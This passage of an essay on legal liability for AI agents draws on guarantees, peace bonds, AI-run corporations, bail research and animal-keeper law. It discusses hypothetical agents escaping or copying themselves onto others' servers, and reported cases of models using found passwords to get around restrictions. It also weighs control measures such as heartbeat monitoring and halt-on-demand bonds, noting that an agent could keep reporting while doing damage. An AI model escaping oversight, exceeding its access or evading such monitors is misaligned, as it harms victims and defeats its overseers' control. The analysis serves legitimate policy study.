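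Under the Restatement, the answer depends on what the retraining changed. If version 4 would have caused $2 million of the damage anyway, the bank would owe that amount, and the change would release it from the other $1 million. Proving the split would require running both versions on August's orders, which is possible only if the developer has kept version 4 and the logs are complete. If version 5 could also borrow money in the company's name, the bank could argue that it now faced a fundamentally different risk and owed nothing.

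The result changes again if the contract says only "the company's booking agent", because the developer can then retrain the model without anyone altering the contract. According to Inner Temple Library's *Hackney Empire Ltd v Aviva Insurance Ltd* (2013), the rule in *Holme v Brunskill* applies only when the parties vary the terms of the contract that the surety guaranteed. The bank would therefore probably remain liable for the retrained model, even if its engineers had never seen it.

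Most commercial guarantees include a clause in which the guarantor consents to future changes, to try to avoid these arguments. But in *Triodos Bank v Dobbs*, the Court of Appeal held that such a clause didn't cover an arrangement that was really a new agreement, as Mondaq's *Does a variation to an obligation arising under a facility agreement discharge* explains. Lawyers ask whether the change falls within the "purview" of the guarantee, and Courtney's *Rethinking the Variation Rule for Guarantees* calls that concept a source of controversy. A routine update to a booking agent should fall within it. Replacing the agent with one that runs the whole company probably would not.

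| The bank's promise | What the bank probably owes on the $3 million |
|---|---|
| Guarantee of a contract that names version 4, in England | Nothing |
| The same guarantee in California | Nothing |
| The same guarantee under the Restatement | $2 million, or nothing if the risks are fundamentally different |
| Guarantee with advance consent to updates | $3 million, unless the parties have in effect made a new agreement |
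| Guarantee of a contract that names no version | $3 million |
| Indemnity for losses caused by whichever model the company uses | $3 million |

The last promise is the most useful to the port and the riskiest for the bank. A bank that made it would want the right to test each new version and to withdraw its cover before the company switched to it. That seems reasonable, provided the port gets enough notice to disconnect the agent.

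### Sureties for good behaviour

Some sureties guaranteed a person's conduct rather than a debt. In the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), the jurist William Blackstone described how magistrates dealt with people who seemed likely to commit a crime. A magistrate could make such a person sign a bond admitting a debt of, say, £100 to the Crown, and find friends or relatives to sign as sureties. The debt lapsed if the person kept the peace for a stated time. Otherwise, the Crown could collect from everyone who had signed. Someone who refused to find sureties could go to jail.

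Blackstone wrote that minors and married women were to find security "by their friends only", without signing themselves, because the law of the time regarded them as incapable of taking on a debt. This old legal guarantee covered a person's future conduct without needing that person to owe anything, so it is a closer model for an AI guarantee than the performance bond. This kind of guarantee is closely related to bail, in which sureties answer for a defendant's appearance in court.

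Blackstone traced the practice to frankpledge, a medieval system in which men belonged to groups of about ten, called tithings. If one man committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Blackstone credited King Alfred with the idea, although later historians date the full system to after the Norman Conquest.

These arrangements relied on people who knew each other. A young man who didn't care about owing the Crown £100 might still have hesitated to make his uncle pay it, and the uncle could keep an eye on him. An AI agent has no obvious reason to spare its guarantor. A developer might train it to do so, but then the training would restrain the agent and the bond would add little. Frankpledge might work better between AI companies than between agents. If every developer had to pay when another developer's agents escaped, they would all want to inspect each other's tests. Unlike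 medieval neighbours, however, they would have trade secrets to protect, which could make them reluctant to allow inspections.

Peace bonds also did not compensate victims, since the money went to the Crown. A modern version could pay victims first, but only up to the fixed sum.

### Giving an AI duties and money of its own

Some scholars would solve the problem by making the AI, or something close to it, a real principal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AIs and owned by identified humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a cryptographic key to the A-corp and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with those permissions would legally be the A-corp's own act, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions.

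An A-corp would make much of surety law workable, because it could owe damages, default on them and sign a counter-indemnity. It would also help with retraining. American courts generally release a guarantor if the principal's identity changes in a way that significantly increases the risk, according to vLex's *Guarantor's Defenses*, and it is difficult to say whether a retrained agent is still the same agent. Arbel and colleagues compare the puzzle to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. An A-corp would remain the same legal person whichever model was running it, just as a company survives a change of staff. The guarantor could still object to new risks, but could not claim that its principal no longer existed.

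Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave better than agents without assets. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an AI manager would take care not to lose them in a lawsuit. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* makes a similar argument and suggests that a judge could also cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power. Salib and Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give AIs a reason to trade with humans instead of fighting them.

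Whether this would deter an AI is uncertain. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) doubts that taking money from an AI system is anything like fining a person, and points out that an AI can be copied thousands of times overnight. Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that an AI needn't feel a fine to avoid one, as long as it pursues goals that cost money. Fines should then deter a competent agent with long-term plans, but they wouldn't deter one that causes damage through a simple mistake, as the freight company's did, or one that expects to finish its task before anybody sues.

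A more serious difficulty is that victims may recover less money than under the original promise. Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could reach their other assets in some cases and lawmakers could tighten the rule later. Suppose the freight company puts $1 million into an A-corp and lets it run the booking agent. If the agent then causes $2 billion of damage, the victims can claim the $1 million but may lose access to the company's other $19 million. Brakel raises the same objection to AI personhood in general, warning that a firm could hand its riskiest decisions to an AI entity and let it fail.

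Argentina may test the idea. In 2026 its government sent Congress a bill that would allow AI agents to run companies with no human shareholders. Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger presented the bill to a Senate committee in June, saying "Will this work? We don't know", and argued that it was worth trying (Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026)). Critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) fear the country will become a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

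The bill does include a human guarantor of sorts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even its most autonomous type of company needs a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for what the company owes while it is being set up. But the draft releases the promoter from those obligations once the company is properly registered. Someone harmed after that would have to rely on the company's own assets or show that a human administrator had acted wrongfully.

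Opponents in the United States want to bar AI systems from owning any property. A Missouri bill would do this and make an AI's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers states a model law that would place AI under their existing product liability rules. Laws like these would keep humans responsible but leave a guarantor with no recourse against the AI.

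Lawmakers who prefer the A-corp could require each one to hold a minimum sum before it starts work. This would answer much of the complaint about empty shells, but a human owner would have to supply the money at first, in effect posting a bond for the AI's behaviour. A guarantor would gain new recourse only if the A-corp later earned and kept money.

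## What does bail show about guaranteeing someone who can flee?

Anyone who posts a bond for an AI's behaviour takes a risk like that of an American bail bondsman, who promises a court that a criminal defendant will turn up for trial and owes money if the defendant flees. Economists have studied thousands of these cases, so there is some evidence on what a guarantor can do about a principal who doesn't want to be found.

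### From arrest to forfeiture

Suppose a judge sets bail at $20,000 for a man charged with burglary. If he has the money, he can leave it with the court and get it back after attending every hearing. If he doesn't, his family can go to a bondsman, who charges a premium of about 10 per cent (here $2,000) and keeps it whatever happens. The bondsman usually also asks for collateral worth the full $20,000, such as the title to a house, and has relatives co-sign. The court then releases the man in return for the bondsman's written promise to pay, typically without receiving any cash at that point (Sawyer 2022, *All profit, no risk*). Insurance companies back most bondsmen, and six insurers underwrote 76 per cent of the bail bonds written in 2021, according to the Center for American Progress.

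If the man misses a hearing, the judge can declare the bond forfeited and issue a warrant for his arrest. Laws in 38 states give the bondsman a grace period before payment is due (at least six months in ten of them). The bondsman owes nothing if the man is back in court before it ends. Otherwise the court can demand the $20,000, and the bondsman can sell the family's collateral to cover it. Many states refund some or all of the money if the man turns up later (remission). Bondsmen have six months to ask for a refund in Alabama and ten years in Maryland.

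A bail bond costs more than ten times as much per dollar promised as Talbot's construction bonds did. *The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) reports that bondsmen have said they need 95 per cent of their clients to appear in court to break even.

### The right to fetch a defendant back

Bondsmen can also seize the principal, a right no construction surety has. The classic statement of this right is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Taintor* (1872). Connecticut had charged Edward McGuire with grand larceny, and two sureties joined him in promising to pay $8,000 if he failed to appear. McGuire went to New York, where officers arrested him over a burglary in Maine and handed him over to that state. He was in custody in Maine when Connecticut called his case, and he was later sentenced there to fifteen years. The sureties argued that the law itself had made his appearance impossible.

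The Court made the sureties pay. It accepted that sureties are released if the defendant dies, or if the state that took their promise itself sends him away. But these sureties had let McGuire leave Connecticut when they could have stopped him. The Court quoted an old saying that sureties have their principal "on a string". They could follow him into another state, break into his house if necessary, and hold him until they could deliver him, without a new warrant. Three justices dissented because they thought a surrender under federal law should release the sureties.

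The sureties were thus liable partly because they had power over McGuire. A guarantor who could have kept hold of the principal but didn't had a poor excuse for not paying.

This power stops at the national border. An American bounty hunter who seized a client in Toronto could not rely on *Taylor v. Taintor*. Sawyer reports that for-profit companies dominate bail only in the United States and the Philippines, and that promising to pay a defendant's bail for a fee is a crime in England and Canada. Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin had also banned commercial bail by the time Helland and Tabarrok wrote, and Illinois has since abolished money bail.

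### Do bondsmen make a difference?

Helland and Tabarrok used Justice Department data on felony cases from 1988 to 1996, drawn from about 40 jurisdictions and designed to represent the 75 most populous US counties. They compared four kinds of release. Some defendants only promised to return (release on their own recognizance). Some paid the court a deposit of up to 10 per cent of their bail and owed the rest if they didn't appear. Others paid the full sum in cash or used a bondsman. In the raw figures, which cover about 36,000 defendants, release through a bondsman had the best results.

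| Type of release | Missed at least one court date | Still missing a year later, among those who missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 26% | 32% |
| Deposit with the court | 21% | 33% |
| Full cash bail | 20% | 40% |
| Bondsman | 17% | 21% |

These groups differ in other ways, since judges usually release people on a promise when the charges are less serious. Helland and Tabarrok estimated how likely each defendant was to get each type of release, given the charge, the county, and the defendant's age, sex, criminal record and past missed court dates. They then paired defendants who had almost identical probabilities but received different types of release. If two men each had a 30 per cent chance of getting a bondsman, and only one did, any difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from the bond.

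Among matched defendants, those with bondsmen missed court 7.3 percentage points less often than those released on a promise, and 3.9 points less often than those who had paid a deposit. They did no better than defendants who had left their own cash. Among defendants who missed court, those with bondsmen were less likely to still be missing a year later, by 17 points compared with release on a promise and nearly 26 points compared with cash bail.

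Cash and a bondsman therefore seem about equally good at getting people to court, but only the bondsman has a reason to look for those who don't come. The police are also supposed to look for them, but Baltimore alone had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants in 1999. But the 26-point gap probably overstates what pursuit achieves. As Helland and Tabarrok point out, someone who abandons a large sum of their own money has usually decided to disappear for good, while someone who only made a promise may have forgotten the date.

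A more serious weakness is that bondsmen choose their clients. Sawyer cites a New York bondsman who turns people away if he thinks the family couldn't cover his costs. Helland and Tabarrok did not match defendants on wealth or family ties, and a man whose mother will put up her house as collateral may be more likely to attend court even without a bondsman. They tried to detect such hidden differences by comparing how often police rearrested matched defendants for new crimes, and found almost the same rate for those with bondsmen as for those released on a promise or a deposit. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people who are equally likely to reoffend may still differ in how likely they are to flee.

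Researchers also disagree about who recaptures defendants who flee. Helland and Tabarrok thought that bondsmen and their agents recaptured almost all of their own fugitives. But in Salt Lake County in 2015, according to Sawyer, bondsmen returned only 13 per cent of the 928 defendants who had missed court while on bond, and the police returned the rest. Bondsmen could still account for much of the 17-point difference if the 13 per cent were mostly people whom the police would never have found, although the two figures come from different places and decades.

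### Philadelphia stops asking for cash

A newer study, Ouss and Stevenson's *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2022), found no benefit from bail money. In February 2018 Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his prosecutors would stop requesting cash bail for 25 kinds of offence, which made up nearly two-thirds of the city's cases. Ouss and Stevenson examined 22,589 cases from the six months before the announcement and the five months after. They compared the change among defendants the policy covered with the change among those it didn't, so that anything affecting both groups would cancel out.

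Magistrates kept the power to set cash bail, but many followed Krasner's lead. The share of eligible defendants released with no conditions rose by 11 percentage points, from about half. The share held in jail hardly changed, because most of the people who benefited would have got out anyway by agreeing to supervision or paying $500 or less. The reform is therefore a useful test of whether a financial threat improves the behaviour of people who are already free. Missed court dates fell by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and Ouss and Stevenson could rule out a rise of more than about 0.9 points. They also found no increase in new criminal charges.

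Those limits are looser than they look, because only about 11 in every 100 eligible defendants got easier terms as a result of the reform, and averaging over all 100 dilutes any effect on those 11. For the people whose terms changed, Ouss and Stevenson could not rule out a rise in missed court dates of about nine points, which is larger than Helland and Tabarrok's 7.3. Their limit was much tighter, at one or two points, for offences where the reform mainly reduced cash bail. But the central estimate behind that limit implies that removing bail cut missed court dates by 19 points, when only 20 per cent of that group had been missing them. An effect that large is hard to believe, so the tighter limit deserves some caution.

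The two studies also tested different things. Bondsmen are less common in Philadelphia than elsewhere, because defendants there pay a 10 per cent deposit directly to the court. For most of the defendants it affected, the reform therefore removed a small financial threat, not a bondsman who would pursue them. Helland and Tabarrok had already found that deposits worked only slightly better than a bare promise to appear. Ouss and Stevenson's result is good evidence that small sums add little incentive for people facing minor charges, who already risk arrest if they don't appear. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a $20,000 bond with a bondsman looking for the defendant.

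The threat of losing money doesn't help much with defendants who simply forget their court date. Ouss and Stevenson cite an experiment by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah in which text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 per cent. Bondsmen send reminders too, often to the defendant's mother, so part of their success may come from the reminders rather than the financial threat.

Missed court dates did rise in Kentucky when a programme removed bail for people arrested for minor offences and released them automatically. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Unlike Philadelphia's reform, it also cut the time people spent in jail, by 43 per cent, so some of the increase may have come from people who would otherwise have been in jail and unable to miss a hearing.

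### Bonds that nobody collects

A bondsman has little reason to chase a missing client if the court never asks for the money. Sawyer, writing for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against money bail, found reports of serious problems with forfeitures in at least 28 states. Bondsmen and their insurers owed an estimated $26 million in Harris County, Texas, and at least $35 million in Dallas County. Dayton (2016) reported in *Bonds, delinquent bonds* that bail companies owed Hawaii more than $2.4 million, with some debts dating from 2001.

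Bail companies often don't pay what they owe because officials neglect to collect it. Officials have to notify the bondsman and the insurer on time, sue if they don't pay, and stop them from writing new bonds, all of which takes time from more urgent work. GAO's *Justice Department* reviewed four federal districts and found that one had collected everything bail companies owed. Another had collected only 9.7 per cent, mostly because federal prosecutors had not acted. Bondsmen have learned to rely on this neglect. A North Carolina prosecutor whom Sawyer quotes said that the bondsman "sits back and waits" for the sheriff to find the defendant.

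Bondsmen reply that they face severe penalties for not paying. One told Law360, in *4 Takeaways From PPI's New Report On The Bail Industry*, that an unpaid judgment would bar both him and his insurer from posting bail. That penalty is strong where officials enforce it, but in Pinellas County, Florida, auditors found that three insurers had backed more than 7,000 new bonds while they had unpaid judgments against them.

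The share of the money that goes missing is harder to establish. Texas doesn't publish separate figures for forfeited bail, according to Right on Crime (2026), a conservative group that works on criminal justice. The chairman of Harris County's bail board guessed in 2025 that forfeitures happen "less than 1%, maybe 1%" of the time. Sawyer reports that insurers lose less than one per cent on bail bonds, against about 13 per cent on other surety bonds. But insurers pay only when the bondsman fails to, so their losses would be low even if courts collected every dollar. Most defendants who miss a hearing come back. In Helland and Tabarrok's raw figures, fewer than 4 per cent of all defendants with bondsmen were still missing after a year. The unpaid judgments are better evidence of a problem than the insurers' low losses.

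### Turning up and behaving well

A bail bond mainly guarantees that the defendant will appear. If a defendant charged with burglary attends every hearing but breaks into three houses in between, the bondsman usually owes nothing, because a new arrest is not normally a ground for forfeiture. So the bondsman has no direct financial reason to prevent burglaries. Helland and Tabarrok's findings are consistent with this. In their raw data, police rearrested 12 per cent of defendants with bondsmen and about 15 per cent of those released on a promise to appear, but the difference disappeared after similar defendants were matched.

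Even when a court sets bail with public safety in mind, the amount may be unrelated to the harm the defendant goes on to cause. Ouss and Stevenson mention a man in Wisconsin who drove into a parade and killed six people while free on $1,000 bail, which was the most anyone could have collected on the bond.

Almost all the evidence that bail works is about whether defendants appear in court. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy bail for AI, because a promise to answer for an agent's future harms guarantees good behaviour, which makes it closer to Blackstone's peace bonds.

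### What an AI lacks and a developer could supply

Bail works as well as it does because the bondsman knows how much money is at risk, has only one person to find, and learns of a breach as soon as the defendant misses a court date. The defendant also usually cares about whoever pledged the collateral, such as a mother who would lose her house if he fled.

A judge chooses a bail amount to influence the defendant, so it needn't match any loss. People harmed by an AI want their losses paid, and nobody knows in advance how large those losses will be. A developer and a regulator could easily agree on a $20 million bond, but it might not cover the losses.

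Detecting a breach is harder, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. A developer could make it easier by requiring every running agent to report to a central server each minute, and by cancelling the passwords and payment rights of any that stopped reporting. This would catch an agent that had escaped but not one that kept reporting while doing damage, just as a court can't tell from a defendant's attendance at hearings whether he is committing burglaries while on bail.

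An agent can run as many copies at once, and copies held by other people are a separate and larger problem. But until a copy gets out, the developer has more control over its agent than any bondsman has over a client, because it can stop an agent on its own servers without having to find it or force its way into a building.

No developer can give an AI agent the equivalent of a mother who would lose her money if the defendant fled, so the threat of forfeiture would have to influence the people who build and run the agent. A guarantor would therefore have to rely more on recapture than bail does. Helland and Tabarrok's figures suggest that in bail, money alone gets most defendants to court but does little to bring back the rest.

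Recapture needs legal authority as well as technical skill. The freight company had no right to enter its subcontractor's servers, and no court would give it the powers that the sureties had over McGuire. It could have obtained a similar power by contract, by requiring the subcontractor to agree in advance to let it shut down any copy, though such a clause would be useless against a thief. Under the reasoning in *Taylor v. Taintor*, a guarantor who lets an agent go where the guarantor can't follow should bear the consequences.

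The grace period would also have to be shorter. Six months does limited harm when one burglar is missing, but at the rate the freight company's losses grew, even 90 days would have allowed $1.8 billion of damage.

The part of bail that transfers best to AI agents is probably the promise to produce the defendant on demand. A developer could post a bond promising to halt every copy of an agent within an hour of a regulator's order, and forfeit $5 million each time it failed. The regulator could test this at any time, before the agent had hurt anyone, and the result would be as clear as whether a defendant appeared in court. The bond would give the developer a reason to keep its agents where it could halt them, provided that someone collected the forfeited money, but it would not compensate victims or prevent harm done within the hour. The unpaid debts in Texas and Hawaii suggest that the developer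 should deposit the money beforehand, so that the regulator never has to sue for it.

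## When does an animal's keeper answer for it, and for how long?

A tiger's keeper has to pay for the harm it does, sometimes including harm it does after it escapes, even though he never signed a promise to answer for it as a bail bondsman does for a defendant. Animals also resemble AI agents in ways that defendants don't, because they act on their own but own nothing and can't owe anybody money. Courts have been deciding who pays for the harm animals do since Roman times.

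### Tigers, dogs and what the keeper knew

English judges held the keeper of an animal from a naturally dangerous species, such as lions or bears, strictly liable for the harm it did, however careful he had been. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that the owner must "at his peril, keep them up safe from doing hurt", and *Strict Liability* (2016), a chapter on Missouri law, traces that state's rule to the same passage. The keeper of an animal from a tame species, such as dogs, was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency, which lawyers call scienter. Another household member's knowledge could count as the keeper's, and Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, mentions a father who was liable because his nine-year-old daughter knew. Without scienter, the victim had to prove that the keeper had been careless.

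American law still follows this pattern. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), a summary of the law that many courts follow, defines a wild animal in section 506 as one that people don't customarily use for service at the time and place it is kept. Under section 507, the possessor of a wild animal is liable even after taking the utmost care. *Wild Animals or Abnormally Dangerous Domestic Animals* (2016) explains that section 509 extends this strict liability to the possessor of a domestic animal who "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its class. Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement (Third) keep both rules but define a wild animal as one belonging to a category that people haven't generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

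England replaced its old rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if people in the British Islands don't commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe damage, or any damage they do is likely to be severe. For all other animals, section 2(2) sets three conditions:

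- the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe
- that likelihood came from characteristics not normally found in the species, or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances"
- the keeper knew of those characteristics

Under either rule, a keeper can escape liability if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or the victim willingly accepted the risk.

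### An elephant, three horses and a cow

The rule for dangerous species covers animals that were never fierce, as the Queen's Bench Division held in *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). A married couple with dwarfism were working in a booth at a circus funfair when someone brought in a dog, against the rules. The dog irritated a passing elephant, which knocked down the booth and injured the wife. The Burmese elephant was tame and hadn't acted out of savagery, but Devlin J held the circus liable because the law classed all elephants as dangerous and the dog owner's misconduct was no excuse. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its agent had a perfect record, or that a stranger's malicious message had triggered the harm.

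American law makes a keeper answer for fewer kinds of harm. In *Byram v. Main* (1987), a Maine court quoted the Restatement's view that a keeper answers only for harm that the animal's known or natural tendencies make likely. If a tame bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, its keeper isn't strictly liable to the driver who hits it.

The leading case on tame species is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, something frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through two fences and ran about a mile to a main road, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the horses' keepers, the Henleys, had not been careless about their fencing, so the case depended on the second condition in section 2(2). By three votes to two, the Lords held that a tendency that is normal only in special circumstances,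 such as a horse's tendency to bolt when frightened, meets this condition. The Henleys therefore had to pay. Mulheron notes that this reading seems to cover almost every accident, since an animal that hurts someone is usually doing what its species normally does in some situation.

A keeper's knowledge of the species can be enough for liability too. Mulheron describes a horse that had never reared before the day it threw a 17-year-old trainee and fell on her. The owner of the yard was liable because experienced keepers know that horses can rear. In another case, a cow upset at losing its calf climbed a high gate and jumped a 12-foot cattle grid before a car hit it. The farmers weren't liable because nobody knew that cows could do that.

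### Do published safety tests count as knowledge?

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and publish many of the results. Suppose a developer reports that in some tests its new agent used passwords it had found to get around a restriction. If the agent later breaks into a stranger's payroll system with a stolen password, the developer can hardly deny that it knew the agent tended to do this. Much as the owner of Ivor's yard knew about horses, a company that builds similar agents now knows what they can do, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins by their models. Even a developer that had published nothing might therefore struggle to deny that it knew.

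But the published tendency has to match the harm. The South Carolina Bar (2019) advises that an owner who knows of an animal's dangerous tendency is strictly liable only for harm that results directly from it. A report about stolen passwords wouldn't have helped the ports in the freight company example, because their losses came from faulty instructions.

A keeper may not have to answer for rare behaviour. Mulheron discusses a horse called Gem that galloped out of control while wearing a new kind of bridle. According to the bridle's manual, fewer than one per cent of horses reacted so exuberantly, and two of the three appeal judges doubted that anything so rare could be a characteristic. On that reasoning, a developer might not answer for an agent that misbehaves in one test run out of 200, even though it would misbehave about 5,000 times in a million runs.

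The freight company may never have read its supplier's test results, and in England it could escape liability for that reason, because the keeper must actually know of the tendency. The American phrase "reason to know" would probably cover a business that ignored a published warning about its own software. Lord Scott, who dissented in *Mirvahedy*, complained that the English rule treats ignorant keepers better than expert ones. That flaw would be serious for AI, because a developer could reduce its liability by testing less. The rule for dangerous species doesn't have this problem, since the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant.

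### Is a general model a tiger or a dog?

Jack Nelson, the lawyer who compared the AI companies' position to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked, told Tucker that accountability would depend on what the companies knew, how well they understood the dangers and what guardrails they had. Those are mostly questions about negligence. The rule for dangerous species makes the owner of an escaped tiger liable even if the cage had an excellent lock. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". A company that had tested its agents carefully would therefore have good reason to reject the comparison with a tiger.

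Courts classify animals by species and ignore individual temperament, but they have disagreed about the test. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a zoo camel had crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The zoo's longtime camel keeper testified that camels have no natural tendency to bite people. The visitor lost because people around the world use camels as working animals and the zoo didn't know that this one was dangerous. The 1971 Act would probably reverse that result, since few people in Britain keep camels.

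A general-purpose AI model easily passes the Restatement (Second) test for a domestic animal, because companies build such models to serve people. The other two tests count an animal as wild only if it is both undomesticated and dangerous, so they would probably class an everyday chatbot with the dog too. But an unreleased model being tested by its developer for hacking ability, with the usual safety filters off, is more like a tiger, because it is neither in common use nor safe without restraint.

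A judge who borrowed from animal law might do better to classify an AI model together with its permissions and safeguards, rather than the model alone. A tiger is equally dangerous by nature inside its cage and outside it, but a company can turn the same model into a recipe assistant or an agent that moves money overnight. Some reformers would avoid the comparison by declaring the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

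The choice matters less for expert developers, because under *Mirvahedy* an expert keeper of a tame species is often strictly liable anyway. It matters most for ordinary businesses that use agents and know little about them.

### How long the keeper stays liable after an escape

Under Roman law, an owner's ordinary liability for a wild animal ended when it escaped. According to Justinian's *Institutes*, a legal textbook issued in 533, nobody could use the ordinary claim for animal damage against a man whose bear had run away, because he no longer owned it. A separate rule banned people from keeping bears, lions and some other animals near public roads, and made those who did pay double for most of the damage.

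American law usually keeps the captor liable for longer. Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau, in a 2024 commentary summarised by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024), explain that someone whose captive wild animal escapes generally remains liable for the damage it does, even though he may lose ownership of it, especially if it joins an existing wild population. Under section 508 of the Restatement (Second), strict liability ends once the animal has returned to its natural state in a place where its species is native. A fox that escapes in Vermont and settles in the woods adds little to the danger from the foxes already there, but a tiger would add a great deal.

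No AI is native to anywhere, so under this rule the developer of an escaped secret model might stay liable indefinitely. The case for releasing a keeper from liability is stronger if thousands of strangers already run identical copies, as they can with an open-weight model.

Under section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971*, if an animal stops belonging to anyone or being in anyone's possession, as when it escapes, its last keeper remains responsible "until another person becomes a keeper". Under section 6(4), someone who takes the animal in to prevent damage or return it doesn't become its keeper merely by holding it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would remain liable for an agent that had copied itself to a rented server, and a hosting company that locked up the copy wouldn't become liable by doing so. The developer would probably argue that the hosting company had already taken possession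 of the copy without knowing it, and a court would have to decide whether that made it the keeper.

The English rule would do less for the victims of the freight company's agent. The subcontractor deliberately installed and ran the second copy, which would make the subcontractor its keeper. The freight company could then argue that it had never kept that copy, or that its responsibility had passed to the subcontractor.

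New Hampshire has a tougher rule for wild boar. In the late 1800s, the owner of a game park in Croydon imported boars from Germany. The Associated Press reports that boars have since escaped by rooting under fences and slipping through holes that hunters cut. The New Hampshire Statutes' *Wild Boar* (1949) requires owners to keep boars enclosed at all times, and *Liability* (1949) makes an owner who breaks that duty pay for all the damage the boars do. A third section, *Abatement* (1949), lets people harmed by boars at large or their progeny claim from the owner or from whoever brought boars into the state, if nobody captures or kills the animals within a time limit.

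The park's responsibility has lasted for many generations of boars. The New Hampshire Fish and Game Department's *Feral Swine in New Hampshire* still describes free-ranging boars as escaped private property, and attributes those in the state's southwest to the park. In 2025 the state attorney general's office advised that hunters need the park's permission to shoot one. The advice amused local hunters, who had been shooting the boars freely for more than three generations, according to Valley News (2025).

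New Hampshire's rule on boars may be the closest existing model for AI copies, because whoever introduces the animals also answers for their descendants. It works there partly because the boars have one obvious source. With AI, someone would have to prove that a copy came from a particular developer's model, which would be harder if a stranger had altered it.

| Rule | Who answers after an escape | An AI agent that copies itself to a stranger's server |
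|---|---|---|
| Justinian's *Institutes*, for wild animals | Usually nobody | Nobody |
| Restatement (Second), section 508 | The last possessor, until the animal returns to the wild where it is native | The developer, unless many free copies already exist |
| *Animals Act 1971*, section 6(3) | The last keeper, until someone else becomes one | The developer, until someone else takes possession |
| New Hampshire Statutes, for wild boar | The owner or whoever introduced them, including for their offspring | The developer, including for later copies |

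### Handing over the animal

Under Roman law, if a domestic animal such as a mule kicked a neighbour's slave, its owner could either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the neighbour. Lawyers call the second option noxal surrender, and the Romans also applied it to wrongs committed by enslaved people. The claim followed the animal, so if the owner had sold the mule, the neighbour claimed from the buyer, and if the mule died before the case got under way, the claim ended.

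Under noxal surrender, an owner never had to lose more than the animal was worth, so one kick could not ruin a poor farmer. Victims bore the rest of the loss. The freight company would gladly accept the same terms, because it could give the ports an agent that costs $200,000 a year and keep its $20 million. This would be much like putting the agent in an A-corp with almost no money.

Surrender could hurt a frontier developer more, since its best model might be worth billions of dollars. But the developer could hand over a copy and keep using the original, unless a court made it delete every other copy and could check that it had. The victims would also receive a system that had already caused serious harm. They might be able to sell it, but only to someone willing to run it.

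### Abandoned robots and the case for agency law

In *Python Hunting* (2025), Kerri Lynn Stone and Joshua Stone defend the animal comparison for a problem that ordinary lawsuits can't solve. They start with the Burmese pythons that now infest the Florida Everglades. Pet owners or breeders probably released the first ones, and raccoon numbers there have since fallen by 99 per cent. Florida has nobody to sue, and no defendant could afford to repair the damage anyway. Stone and Stone fear that AI-controlled objects could outlast their owners in the same way. A self-driving taxi, for example, might keep collecting fares and paying for its own electricity after its owner went out of business.

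They suggest that some "species" of AI may need the strict rule for dangerous animals, while others could fall under a gentler rule like the one for pets. Since neither rule helps when the owner has vanished, they also want money set aside in advance. Owners would register each risky robot and pay a fee based on how hard the robot would be to catch. Anyone who captured an abandoned robot would collect the money, and an owner who disposed of a robot properly would get some or all of the fee back. A regulator could test whether an owner still had control by asking the owner to have the robot carry out an instruction within a set time.

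The fee would pay for catching the robot but not for the damage it did, although Stone and Stone also raise the possibility of a bond or compulsory insurance for that. Their scheme suits physical machines better than software, because an official can tag a taxi, but a copied program may not keep its tag. The control test, which resembles a bond for halting an agent on demand, should work for both, at least for copies the owner knows about.

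Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, prefers to compare AI to an employee. She argues that comparisons with animals, products and slaves all lead to a human paying because the AI can't. She would therefore apply vicarious liability and hold the people who control an AI strictly liable. She thinks the law can induce only these people to take precautions and limit how much they use the AI, since victims can do little to protect themselves.

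Lior disagrees more with the reasoning behind the animal comparison than with its result, because both approaches can make a person pay even if they were careful. The approaches differ most after an escape. An employer generally answers only for what employees do in the course of their work, so a company could argue that an agent that broke out and attacked a stranger was no longer working for it, whereas a tiger's keeper could not make that argument. The animal rule therefore seems to protect victims of rogue agents better, while Lior's approach is more natural for an agent that causes harm while doing its job.

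### Where the comparison breaks down

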